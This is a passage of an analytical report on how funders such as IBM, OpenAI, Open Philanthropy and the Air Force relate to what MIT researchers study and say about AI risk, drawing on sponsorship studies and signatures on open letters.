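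MIT's elevated-risk review still applies to all three countries. *Elevated-risk review process* (2024) describes a faculty committee that considers the academic side of each project, a staff committee that handles compliance, and a Senior Risk Group made up of the vice president for research, the general counsel and a vice provost. Gifts from the three countries go to the Gift Acceptance Committee.

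MIT's *Risk Categories for Elevated Risk Reviews* (2024) tells reviewers to ask whether someone could use the results against American security or to violate people's rights in the partner's country. Unusually for an MIT funding rule, it covers the harm that research might do as well as who pays for it. That is clearly the right question for an AI project on face recognition, but the same project wouldn't automatically get this review if an American company or the Pentagon paid for it. Israel isn't on the list of countries that trigger the review either, although MIT can add individual projects from unlisted countries.

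MIT's ties to two Chinese AI companies tested the new process. In 2018, CSAIL signed a five-year research agreement with iFlytek, which makes speech-recognition software. The same year, MIT formed an AI research alliance with SenseTime, a face-recognition company whose founder earned his PhD at MIT. In October 2019 the US government put both companies on a trade blacklist, accusing them of helping China repress Muslims in Xinjiang. The blacklist restricts exports of American technology to a company but doesn't forbid universities from taking its money, so MIT could still choose whether to accept it.

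MIT ended the iFlytek agreement in February 2020 after reviewing it under the tougher process, Wired reported. Maria Zuber, then vice president for research, referred to concerns about security and human rights, but MIT didn't publish its assessment. Critics could fairly object that MIT acted late, since Human Rights Watch had reported on iFlytek's work with the police in Xinjiang the year before CSAIL signed the agreement.

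MIT said it would review its relationships with SenseTime and all the other blacklisted organisations, and change them where necessary. SenseTime objected to the blacklisting and said it obeyed the law. MIT doesn't seem to have announced what it decided.

MIT later asked a group of professors and administrators, including CSAIL director Daniela Rus, to work out its general approach to China. The group set out that approach in *University Engagement with China* (Lester, Tsai and colleagues, 2022). *Managing United States-China university relations and risks* (2023), a *Science* article about MIT's approach, argues that universities need to set their own limits because federal rules can't do it for them.

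### Can a donor still choose the subject?

Fisher and Suri worried about influence over research, and asked whether MIT might be unintentionally promoting an agenda through the gifts it accepts. But the rules that came out of their work barely address this concern.

The red light on academic freedom would rule out a gift that forbids a professor to publish or to criticise the donor, but not one that pays only for research on loss of control over AI, because professors remain free to study discrimination with other funding. MIT's gift principles explicitly let donors designate a department, activity or initiative, and its research contracts also specify the area of work, according to Lester.

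The question about dogma and political agendas comes closest. The Tech (2020) reported that it was a red line in a draft that Suri's committee presented in May 2020. The final version makes it a yellow light. The question is stricter for individuals than for organisations. MIT asks whether an individual's gift *could* commit it to an agenda, but for an organisation it asks whether the gift can reasonably be expected to *require* this.

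Good Ventures would face the stricter question because its money comes from one couple, while an AI company would face the looser one. Both would probably pass, since funding research on a subject doesn't commit MIT to any conclusion about it.

Many of these payments aren't gifts. The Gift Acceptance Committee doesn't review research contracts or consortium fees, so it wouldn't normally review IBM's and OpenAI's agreements. Fisher and Suri wanted another committee to design a process for such agreements, but it is unclear whether MIT ever created one.

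MIT has tightened its rules on outside jobs. Its *Key Policy Guidelines*, updated in December 2025, bar full-time staff from management roles with titles such as president at any outside organisation, including a foundation, unless they are on leave. It is unclear whether this is related to Max Tegmark's move from president to chair of the Future of Life Institute. Staff who sit on outside boards must also stay out of decisions that affect MIT, but they can still help decide which AI risks the organisation campaigns on.

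A committee that judged donors' favourite subjects would have to decide how much research on extinction or bias is enough, and it could steer professors more than any donor does. Morgan's test avoids this problem by measuring only how much a recipient depends on the donor. FutureTech's estimated $4 million a year from Coefficient Giving is below his $5 million limit, but a reasonable person might still ask how freely a research group could disagree with a funder that pays for so much of its work. MIT could help answer that question by publishing how much of each laboratory's money comes from its largest donor.

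## What do studies of research sponsorship show?

Companies that sponsor research tend to steer it toward topics that suit them, and in medicine and nutrition the results also tend to favor the sponsor. But established scientists rarely change topic for a modest grant, so funders mostly attract people who already work on related topics. The studies that include MIT's computer scientists count who has taken company money but don't measure how it affected their research, and nobody appears to have measured that effect in MIT's AI laboratories.

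### How many MIT computer scientists have taken company money?

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) searched the websites and CVs of tenure-track computer science professors at four universities for grants or awards received at any point in their careers from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, IBM and OpenAI. At least a third of the professors had received one by about 2020, and possibly more than three-quarters had.

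| University | Company money | None | Unknown | Share of those known | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 22 | 14 | 30 | 61% | 33% to 79% |
| Stanford | 20 | 16 | 25 | 56% | 33% to 74% |
| Toronto | 17 | 15 | 30 | 53% | 27% to 76% |
| Berkeley | 18 | 27 | 33 | 40% | 23% to 65% |
| All four | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% to 73% |

The last column shows how much each share could vary because of missing information. If none of the 30 MIT professors whose funding is unknown had taken company money, MIT's share would be 22 out of 66, or 33%. If all of them had, it would be 52 out of 66, or 79%. The four ranges overlap so much that MIT's apparent lead may not be real.

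The true share of MIT professors with company money is probably in the upper part of the range. Abdalla and Abdalla found only three with IBM money, yet IBM's joint laboratory with MIT had about 100 active projects in 2020–21. Some of those projects belonged to other departments, but three still looks far too low. Professors like to list a Google research award on a CV because it is an honour, but they may not list a project budget. Abdalla and Abdalla treated published CVs as complete, so some of the 14 professors in the "none" column may also have had company money.

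In the table, one small award from 15 years ago counts as much as a laboratory's reliance on Google funding. The table therefore measures exposure, meaning contact with a funder, not dependence.

The MIT figures for AI ethics are too small to use. Nine professors there had published at least one paper on the ethics or fairness of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. Two had taken company money, two had not, and the other five were unknown, so the share who had could be from 22% to 78%. Across all four universities, 58% of the ethics authors with known funding had taken company money, the same figure as for AI professors in general.

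The study's most quoted figures are higher because they also count PhD funding and past jobs, including internships. Under this wider definition, 84% of all the professors with known histories had a tie to one of the companies, as did 97% of the ethics authors. These percentages are almost certainly too high. A single internship is enough to count someone as having a tie, but ruling out a tie requires knowing about every grant, job and source of PhD funding. People without ties are therefore more likely to be classed as unknown and left out of the calculation. This happened at MIT, where the two ethics authors without company grants became unknown under the wider definition. MIT's share rose from 50% to 100% as a result, although nobody had found another tie.

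The paper's breakdown of AI professors' wider ties to companies also contains a mistake. The rows for Stanford and Berkeley repeat the rows for ethics authors, so the four universities add up to 61 professors with ties, against a stated total of 75. The version with the conference's publication details contains the same mistake. MIT's row and the stated totals agree with the paper's other counts, so the mistake seems to affect only Stanford and Berkeley.

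The Abdallas infer that companies can influence what these professors study, because people who need grants will adjust their work to please whoever gives them. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing the topics or conclusions of professors with and without company money, preferably before and after the first grant. Google may instead have given awards to people whose work it already liked. The Abdallas also say they can't prove that companies intend to influence anyone. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google, so he would count as having a company tie under their wider definition, but he still wrote a paper comparing Google to a tobacco company.

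### Do gas companies get kinder reports?

Almond, Du and Papp (2022) looked for effects of funding on what people write in energy research rather than AI risk. Their paper, *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, covers 26 centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. They named MIT's Energy Initiative and centres at Columbia and Stanford as having particularly large donations from the oil and gas industry.

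Researchers ran 1,168,194 sentences through VADER, a program that scores text using a list of positive and negative words. Centres that relied heavily on fossil fuel companies for funding wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewable energy, and about as positively as the gas industry's associations. Less reliant centres were more positive about solar and hydroelectric power than about gas. The heavily funded centres also wrote more positively about companies that funded them.

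Jason Bordoff, who founded the Columbia centre, and the Columbia economist Geoffrey Heal criticised the method in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025). They pointed out that VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence rather than its attitude to gas. It gave a high positive score, for example, to a sentence about people being happy to have got rid of natural gas. They also found that about a third of the 1,556 passages mentioning natural gas in Columbia's reports weren't sentences; some were tables, page headers or footnotes.

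| Attitude to gas in Columbia's 1,556 passages | VADER | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68% | 24% |
| Neutral | 16% | 65% |
| Negative | 16% | 11% |

These faults are serious, but they don't all undermine the same conclusion. VADER gave positive scores even to plain statements of fact, such as how much carbon dioxide natural gas emits when it burns, probably because its word list rates "natural" as positive. If so, this would raise the scores for gas relative to solar power by the same amount at every centre, which undermines any comparison between fuels but wouldn't explain a difference between centres.

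The objection about the comparison group is harder to answer, because Columbia's centre writes a lot about markets and geopolitics, while many of the less dependent centres concentrate on climate and sustainability. A report on energy security will mention gas in a different context from a report on emissions, whoever funds it. Gas companies may also have looked for centres that already wrote about gas markets, so the difference could reflect which centres they chose to fund rather than any influence on what those centres wrote.

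Some of the results don't fit the theory either. Bordoff and Heal (2025) noted in *Comments on Almond et al*, a shorter critique submitted to the journal, that the less dependent centres were more favourable to oil than the heavily funded ones. Most oil and gas companies earn much more from oil than from gas, so a centre trying to please them should have praised oil. The less dependent centres were also more favourable to gas than to wind power.

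Bordoff has an interest in defending his centre, but his numbers can be checked against the published data. He and Heal also note that Almond and colleagues acknowledge having no causal evidence. The study shows a link between funding and tone, but that link might come from the money, the choice of centres or the choice of subjects, so it doesn't show that gas companies changed anything at MIT.

Its finding on disclosure is more reliable because it doesn't depend on software to judge tone. Only 23% of the reports that the MIT, Columbia and Stanford centres published from 2009 to 2020 explicitly acknowledged their funding. A reader who wanted to allow for the sponsor's interests usually couldn't tell from the report who the sponsor was.

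### Topics and results

A sponsor can get research that serves its interests by choosing which questions to fund, even if no one distorts a conclusion. The tobacco industry did this for decades. Abdalla and Abdalla report that by 1986 its research council had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the work was good science, but most of it was unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who controlled the money, often lawyers, rejected proposals that accepted that nicotine is addictive or that smoking is dangerous. They looked for other possible causes of lung cancer, including keeping birds as pets. Outsiders learned the reasons for these decisions only when lawsuits forced the companies to release their files.

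In 2018, Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of how company sponsors affect research agendas. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor, seven used companies' internal documents, and ten surveyed or interviewed researchers. *The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of researchers who took money from the alcohol industry, cites the review as evidence that sponsorship can move entire fields toward topics that serve commercial interests over public health.

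Fabbri also studied research paid for by food companies. About 40% of the projects were about lack of exercise and 10% were about highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. A soft drink company would much prefer research on exercise to research on its products. Even if every project was honest and well run, the public would still have learned more about exercise than about soft drinks.

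The effect of sponsorship on results varies. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis which found that company-funded nutrition studies reported 3.2% more positive findings than others, a small difference compared with the gap between 40% and 10%. In drug research, sponsors can influence results through the design of a trial. A 2006 overview found that most company-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be accurate and still not show that a competitor's drug works better.

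Researchers disagree about whether working with companies skews academic agendas as a whole. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites studies on both sides and criticises both for often relying on researchers' own accounts of what influenced them, since people may not notice. Looking only at direct payments also misses professors who follow research trends that companies started. Both problems would affect a survey of MIT's AI researchers.

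Research on fossil fuel funding suggests looking for sponsors' influence first in the choice of topic. Jennie Stephens, who co-wrote a survey of oil companies' ties to universities, told Grist, in an article Popular Science republished as *How Big Oil’s big money influences climate research*, that the money doesn't necessarily damage individual studies. She thinks it mainly steers academics toward remedies the industry likes, such as carbon capture, and away from phasing out oil and gas. IBM's preference for reliable business software over research on displaced workers looks similar, although IBM has never hidden its interest in such software.

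### How much does it cost to change a scientist's topic?

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The NIH sometimes invites proposals on a subject it wants more people to study. Myers measured how close each invitation was to a scientist's earlier work and how much money it offered, then looked at who applied.

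Scientists were much more likely to apply for funding when their past work was very similar to the topic being funded, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Larger budgets also attracted more applicants, but their effect was far weaker.

An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated the price of getting scientists to switch direction. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small change, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies usual funding of about $330,000 a year. The published abstract gives no dollar figure but still describes the cost of switching as large.

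By that measure, most of the awards at MIT are too small to turn an established professor toward a new subject. IBM's 2026 awards are worth at most $300,000 for a year, and MIT's own ethics grants are worth much less. Such sums will mainly attract people who were already close to the topic. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for safety research welcomed newcomers, but Myers's results suggest that most applicants would have come from neighbouring fields. The exception is FutureTech's 2022 grant, which at about $3.3 million a year was big enough to change what a laboratory does, partly because the laboratory could hire new people instead of persuading existing staff to change subject.

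Persuading a researcher to change subject probably takes less money in AI than in medicine. A biologist who changes subject may need new animals, equipment and years of specialist knowledge, while someone who studies language models can often move from studying accuracy to studying deception with the same computers and much of the same code. The incentive also depends on the chance of getting the money. A hypothetical $400,000 grant with a one-in-four chance of success is worth $100,000 on average to an applicant, before counting the weeks spent on the proposal. A donor who offers the same $400,000 directly to one professor creates a much stronger incentive.

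It should take even less money to influence students, since they haven't yet built a career on a particular line of research. Myers studied scientists with a record of past work, so these findings are little reassurance about fellowships, student groups or a new professor's first grant.

Steering research with targeted grants isn't necessarily wasteful either. Myers estimated that their extra cost may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them. A foundation that pays more than usual to draw good researchers to a neglected danger could be spending its money well, if it has chosen the right danger.

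### Industry's share of AI research

In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and MIT's Neil Thompson argued in *Science* that companies were taking control of AI research. They noted that companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion. Companies built 96% of the largest AI models that year, up from 11% in 2010. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were already being "priced out".

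Thompson has interests on both sides of this argument, since Coefficient Giving funds his group and he has worked with IBM's laboratory. A foundation worried about AI companies might well welcome his conclusion. But he and his co-authors relied mostly on counts that others can repeat, and researchers without his funders have found the same trend. Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues (2025), in *Irresponsible AI*, cite a separate count by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, who found that 13% of papers at two leading conferences had an author from a big technology company in 2008–09, and 47% did in 2018–19.

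Much of this is research by companies' own employees, which is different from paying a university, and the results depend heavily on what a study counts. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues (2025) counted company funding directly by searching the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten top AI conferences for company names.

| What was counted | Who counted it | Share | Year |
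|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that thank a company for funding | Gnewuch and Ruas | 11% | 2020 |
| Papers with an author from industry | Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson | 38% | 2020 |
| Papers with an author from a big technology company | Birhane and colleagues | 47% | 2018–19 |
| New AI PhDs in North America who went to industry | Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson | Almost 70% | 2020 |

The 11% is a minimum, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder and may not mention free computing. A paper by Google staff might list no funder and so count as unfunded. By 2022 the share had fallen to 9%, perhaps because companies were publishing more of their work on their own websites.

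The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funders and 10 for papers with no funder. This doesn't show that company money made the papers influential, because companies may pick researchers who are already famous, and some of the papers introduce software that its users then have to cite. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and take it to mean that funding explains 13.3% of the variation, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, 1.8%.

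The other differences are much smaller than the phrases "greater insularity" and "larger recency bias" in the paper's full title suggest. Company-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than papers with other kinds of funding cited them, but the equivalent gap was even larger for the other two groups. The work cited by company-funded papers was 4.8 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for unfunded papers. The ten most popular fields received 77% of company-funded papers' citations and 72% of unfunded papers'.

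Company-funded papers therefore draw on much the same fields as other AI papers. This is weak evidence about AI risk, though, because the categories are as broad as "computer vision". A paper on racial bias in face recognition and one on making face recognition faster could cite the same fields.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues make the stronger claim that technology companies have pushed the whole field toward ever larger, general-purpose systems and away from responsible development. Companies have an advantage in work that needs huge amounts of computing. But larger models turned out to work much better, and many academics would have wanted to study them without any encouragement. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reviewed other people's research and didn't try to separate the two explanations. They are also advocates on this issue, and advise their colleagues to consider refusing company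 money.

### Do the findings apply to foundations?

The findings about sponsors' influence on research topics apply most clearly to AI risk research. A foundation that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe chooses which subjects to fund, just as a food company does, but it is usually more open about its choices. Open Philanthropy, for example, published a list of the research it wanted. This openness makes the influence easier to discuss but does not reduce it. The influence may be stronger in a field with one dominant donor than in a field with several competing sponsors.

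Myers's results should carry over too, since the NIH doesn't sell anything. If closeness to past work matters so much when a government agency offers the money, there is no obvious reason it would matter less when a billionaire does.

It is much less clear that foundations bias results, because the evidence comes mainly from sponsors with a product to protect. Coefficient Giving does not profit when a paper exaggerates the danger of chatbots. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that everyone has beliefs and professional interests, and that these differ from a financial conflict, which spreads one set of interests across a whole field. On that view, a donor's sincere fear of extinction is not comparable to a drug company's interest in profits.

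The argument applies better to the donor than to the researcher. A professor who needs a grant renewed has the same financial reason to avoid disappointing the funder whether the money comes from a company or a charity. A large foundation can also spread one set of beliefs across a field by paying for experiments, student groups and policy staff. Some of the field's donors may also have a financial interest, since Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic. RAND took Open Philanthropy's money and still published a reassuring study of chatbots and biological weapons, but one case can't show how often other grantees hold back.

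A good test would compare researchers who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups should have been about equally good and equally interested in the topic when they applied, so the money would probably explain any later difference in what they studied. IBM's laboratory and MIT's ethics programme have together rejected hundreds of proposals. Both presumably know which ones came close, and either could give an independent researcher the rankings without publishing the names.

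## Does the funding source predict how MIT researchers frame AI risk?

No published study answers this question for MIT. In a comparison of ten MIT researchers and groups, the funding source was a poor predictor of which harms they took most seriously, and most had chosen their subject before they received the funding. The clearest exceptions are Neil Thompson's FutureTech and a group that works with IBM. Both took up new subjects around the time they gained a sponsor or in the years after.

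Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of AI researchers that is the closest published evidence on this question. Only 3% were worried about existential risk, though more were worried about controlling future AI. The share worried about existential risk was about the same in universities and companies. If company salaries made people play down that risk, the company share should have been lower. But an employer isn't the same as a funder, and a modest difference is hard to detect when so few people in either group are worried.

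### Ten researchers and their money

The comparison covers the four people who led MIT research on AI or biological risk with Open Philanthropy's money, and Max Tegmark, whose donors share Open Philanthropy's fears. It also includes one case each of funding from IBM, OpenAI and the Air Force, and MIT's two best-known sceptics, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

| Researcher | Main funder and date | Topic before | Topic after | Public view of AI risk |
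|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | Open Philanthropy, between 2020 and 2022 | Robustness | Robustness, then safety tests at OpenAI | AI models fail too easily |
| Neil Thompson | Open Philanthropy, from 2020 | Economics of computing | The same, plus a database of AI risks | Companies dominate AI research |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Open Philanthropy, from 2022 | AI that learns what people want | The same, plus deepfakes | Extinction is one serious risk among several |
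| Max Tegmark | Jaan Tallinn, Erik Otto and federal agencies, dates unclear | Cosmology | How neural networks work inside | Superintelligence could end humanity |
| Kevin Esvelt | Open Philanthropy, from 2019 | Gene editing and its dangers | Pandemics, then chatbots | AI could help someone start a pandemic |
| Luca Daniel | IBM, from about 2018 | Computer models of circuits | Robustness | AI could fail in cars, hiring and lending |
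| Pattie Maes | Media Lab member companies; OpenAI's data and consortium, 2025 | How people use computers | The same, including loneliness | Chatbots can harm users, and extinction is a risk |
| Phillip Isola | US Air Force, date unclear | Computer vision | Also how AI agents cooperate | Extinction is a risk |
| Daron Acemoglu | Hewlett Foundation, from about 2022; OpenAI's consortium, 2025 | Automation and wages | The same | AI threatens workers, and superintelligence should wait |
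| Rodney Brooks | Defense Department, from the 1980s; his own companies | Robots | Robots | Fear of superintelligence is overblown |

Madry is the clearest case of selection, because his subject stayed the same and only the reason for funding it was new. His best-known paper on robustness appeared in 2017, at least three years before the grant, and gave self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection as examples of where the problem mattered. Open Philanthropy later described the same research as a way to improve AI safety. It says MIT staff reviewed that description before publication, so the university had a chance to object to the new framing.

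Hadfield-Menell also looks like a case of selection, at least at MIT. In 2016, as a PhD student at Berkeley, he co-wrote papers on how a robot could learn what a person wants and whether it would let someone switch it off. Open Philanthropy first funded his MIT work six years later. But his adviser, Stuart Russell, had won an FLI grant in 2015, and Open Philanthropy began funding Russell's research centre in 2016. Hadfield-Menell may already have been interested in these questions, or the money may have helped create a laboratory where students would work on them. A before-and-after test that starts when a researcher arrives at MIT can't distinguish between these explanations.

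Tegmark and Esvelt also fit the selection explanation. Both worried about catastrophe before the donors in the table supported them, although Esvelt's subject shifted afterwards.

### Who changed direction?

Daniel is more likely to have been steered by his funding than anyone funded by Open Philanthropy, except possibly Thompson. He had spent most of his career on computer models of electronic circuits. In January 2018, four months after IBM and MIT announced their laboratory, he published a paper with the IBM scientist Pin-Yu Chen and others on measuring how easily an attacker can fool a neural network. The laboratory later paid for more of this work.

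Four months is very little time to find a partner, win an award, do the research and write it up, so Daniel and Chen had probably started before any money from the laboratory reached them. Daniel's knowledge of how small errors spread through a circuit also carries over fairly well to neural networks. The change may therefore have come from meeting a collaborator at IBM, which then paid for the collaboration to continue. That would still be corporate influence, but less direct than a call for proposals.

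The change in Thompson's group was slower and its link to funding is no clearer, since the group added its database of AI risks several years after the first grant. Thompson's public statements have changed less than his group's research topics. He still writes mostly about costs, computing power and who can afford it.

### Who displeased a funder?

Several people at MIT have published results that were unlikely to please a sponsor. Thompson, working with IBM's laboratory, found that most visual tasks weren't yet worth automating. Stephen Casper, an FLI fellow, helped write a sceptical review of AI and biological weapons.

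The best examples come from the Media Lab. At least three of the seven MIT researchers on the trial of ChatGPT and loneliness (Maes, Pat Pataranutaporn and Valdemar Danry) had signed the March 2023 letter asking companies such as OpenAI to stop training more powerful models, but OpenAI still worked with them. In June 2025, Maes and her colleague Nataliya Kosmyna published *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which reported weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with the chatbot than in those who wrote unaided. By then OpenAI was a founding member of the consortium that had given Maes a grant.

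These cases show that researchers can displease a funder, but not how often they hold back. None of the four research leaders funded by Open Philanthropy appears to have argued publicly that the danger of extinction is exaggerated, though that may be because they don't think it is.

### Two different sceptics

Brooks has an obvious business interest in calling robots harmless. He co-founded iRobot, which became known for the Roomba vacuum cleaner and also sold robots to the military, and later Robust.AI, which makes warehouse robots. But he was arguing in the 1980s, before he co-founded iRobot, that intelligence depends on having a body and dealing with the physical world. He doubts other companies' promises about humanoid robots for the same reason, so his argument doesn't always suit his industry.

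Acemoglu is harder to classify. In a 2024 column, *The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong*, he argued that people worried too much about machines with bad aims and too little about people who would misuse AI. Yet he and Tegmark signed a letter on AI policy from Encode, a youth campaign group, and in 2025 he backed a ban on superintelligence.

His reasons are mostly about work. In July 2026 he signed a warning from economists and called the pursuit of artificial general intelligence "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The Stanford economist John Cochrane mocked the warning, saying he was glad no policymaker had tried to steer the development of the steam engine.

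Acemoglu had studied automation for years before the Hewlett Foundation supported the MIT initiative on the future of work that he helps to direct. His latest known sponsor is a consortium that OpenAI helped to found. That funding would, if anything, have encouraged him to view OpenAI's work more favorably, but in the year he won it, he called for a ban on the technology that OpenAI is trying to build.

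### Who signed the open letters?

Three public statements give a rough measure of opinion. FLI organised two, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has funded, organised the third, on extinction.

| Statement | What it called for | MIT faculty known to have signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Isola, Jarillo-Herrero, Maes, Steriade, Tegmark, Verghese |
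| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treating extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Alm, Aral, Esvelt, Hadfield-Menell, Isola, Li, Maes, Tegmark, Videgaray |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | Acemoglu, Wilczek |

The names of the pause letter's signatories come from *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), which copies roughly the first 1,300 entries. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) gives a total of 31,810, so other MIT professors may have signed later. The early list also includes an "MIT Pugilism PhD Student", so the institute evidently hadn't checked every entry. The organisers of the extinction statement confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction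 Statement Press Release*.

In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) names Acemoglu and the physicist Frank Wilczek among the notable signatories of the superintelligence statement, and quotes Tegmark as a leader of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI reported that almost 65,000 people signed within weeks of the statement's release on October 22. The total has since passed 134,000, and very probably includes more MIT professors.

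Only three of the 14 different people in the table (Tegmark, Hadfield-Menell and Esvelt) are known to have had research money from donors worried about catastrophe. Most of the others work in fields that such donors rarely fund, such as the physics of quantum materials (Pablo Jarillo-Herrero), linguistics (Donca Steriade), nuclear engineering (Ju Li) and microbiology (Eric Alm). People with other sponsors also signed. Isola has led a project for the Air Force, Maes works in a laboratory that depends on member companies, and Sinan Aral directs an initiative on the digital economy that is partly funded by companies.

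Starting from the funded researchers gives a different impression. Six MIT research leaders are known to have had such support before May 2023: the same three plus Madry, Thompson and Joshua Tenenbaum, who had a small FLI grant. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists three of the six as signatories.

| Money from donors worried about catastrophe? | Signed the extinction statement | Not on the list |
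|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | 3 |
| None known | 6 | About 1,000 |

Half of the people with this funding signed, compared with about 0.6% of the rest of the faculty. Funding therefore predicts signing, but most of the gap must come from comparing people who study AI or pandemics with historians and chemists. Among computer science professors, one of the two with this funding signed (Hadfield-Menell but not Madry), as did one of the roughly sixty without it (Isola). With only two people in the funded group, one signature changes its signing rate by 50 percentage points.

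Grantees also had some reason to sign the extinction statement, since they could easily see what their funders thought. The donors Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin all signed it, as did five members of Open Philanthropy's staff. But Thompson doesn't seem to have lost anything by not signing. Open Philanthropy's next award to his group is dated two months after the statement, and a larger one followed in 2025.

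It is much harder to say who declined, because a missing name may belong to someone who refused, never heard about the letter or dislikes signing things. Brooks is the clearest objector. In May 2023 he gave the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum an interview headlined *Just Calm Down About GPT-4 Already*. Acemoglu's 2024 column makes him the other known objector. The two have different funders and different complaints, and one of them later signed a stronger statement than the one on extinction.

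A signature on the pause letter is also a crude guide to what someone believes. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, interviewed early signatories for an MIT course. Relatively few were mainly afraid that AI would soon threaten humanity itself. Others wanted to slow down a commercial race or were worried about misinformation. FLI's letter covered propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, which made it easier for people with different concerns to sign.

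### Better explanations than money

Discipline is a better predictor than funding of which harm a researcher emphasises. Madry, a computer scientist, and Thompson, an economist, shared a funder, but Madry studied attacks on AI models and Thompson studied costs. Madry and Daniel had different funders but worked on the same problem. Thompson and Acemoglu also had different funders, but both write about automation. Esvelt, a biologist, worries about pathogens, and Maes, who studies how people use computers, worries about users.

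Training may also shape researchers' vocabulary early. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety back to philosophers of existential risk such as Nick Bostrom. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned their concerns into five technical problems, including how to keep a system from gaming its objective and how to help it handle unfamiliar conditions. A student who learns the field from that list can work on robustness for years without deciding whether extinction is likely. Someone who starts working on robustness through engineering, as Daniel did, may never encounter the philosophy.

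Prior belief explains some of the strongest cases, and the signatures on the pause letter help show when that belief formed. Joshua Engels, the lead author of a 2024 paper from Tegmark's group, signed the letter in 2023 while working at ThirdAI, so he was worried about AI before he joined the group, which shares that concern. Ziming Liu signed as an MIT student already working with Tegmark, so his signature could reflect his own view, his adviser's influence or both.

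Colleagues also influence how researchers frame AI risk, or at least like-minded researchers gather in the same places. Five of the MIT names on the early pause list are from the Media Lab: Maes, Pataranutaporn, Danry, Kosmyna and a postdoc, Nathan Whitmore. They worked closely together and have no known donor in common who is concerned with extinction, so a persuasive email from a colleague might explain their presence on the list better than any grant.

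The effect of career stage is the hardest to judge. Brooks is retired from MIT, and Acemoglu and Wilczek have Nobel Prizes, so none of them needs to please a funder. Hadfield-Menell signed the extinction statement as an assistant professor, but the statement was consistent with what his funder's leaders were saying. The ten don't include the cases that would be informative, such as a junior professor who depends on Coefficient Giving and publicly calls extinction fears silly, or one who depends on OpenAI and calls for it to be shut down.

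Ten hand-picked cases can disprove sweeping claims, such as that funders always decide what researchers think or that nobody changes subject when they get funding. They can't show how often funders decide researchers' views or how often researchers change subject. Two of the ten changed direction, which even in a random sample would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. This sample was far from random, because Brooks and Acemoglu were included for their views and researchers who failed to win grants and left the field are missing.

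### Does catastrophe money crowd out present harms?

Critics of catastrophe funding argue that good students, policy staff and public attention are limited, and that a donor with billions can divert all three towards a speculative danger. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the researcher van Erven called vague talk of catastrophe a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from more urgent problems. He was criticising a survey by AI Impacts, a group that has received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that one such survey needn't exclude other work, and that the different concerns together make a case for care.

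The pause letter started the same dispute. Its first reference is a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two others about the harms of language models, such as bias. The four responded that the letter ignored the people AI systems were already hurting.

Warnings about AI catastrophe seem to draw less attention away from present harms than the critics assume. According to the University of Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in an experiment that people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained alert to its present harms. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that governments should deal with misuse and misinformation while preparing for more serious risks.

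The argument that concern about AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms is stronger inside a university than outside it, because a PhD student usually has to choose one topic, while a newspaper reader can worry about both. MIT's own ethics programme rejects most proposals, so research on present harms is short of money there. That doesn't show that catastrophe funding made the shortage worse, since Moskovitz and Cari Tuna would probably have spent the money on malaria or farm animals before studies of biased hiring software. If catastrophe funding has hurt research on present harms, it is more likely to have drawn away students than money.

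### Does company money crowd out catastrophic risk?

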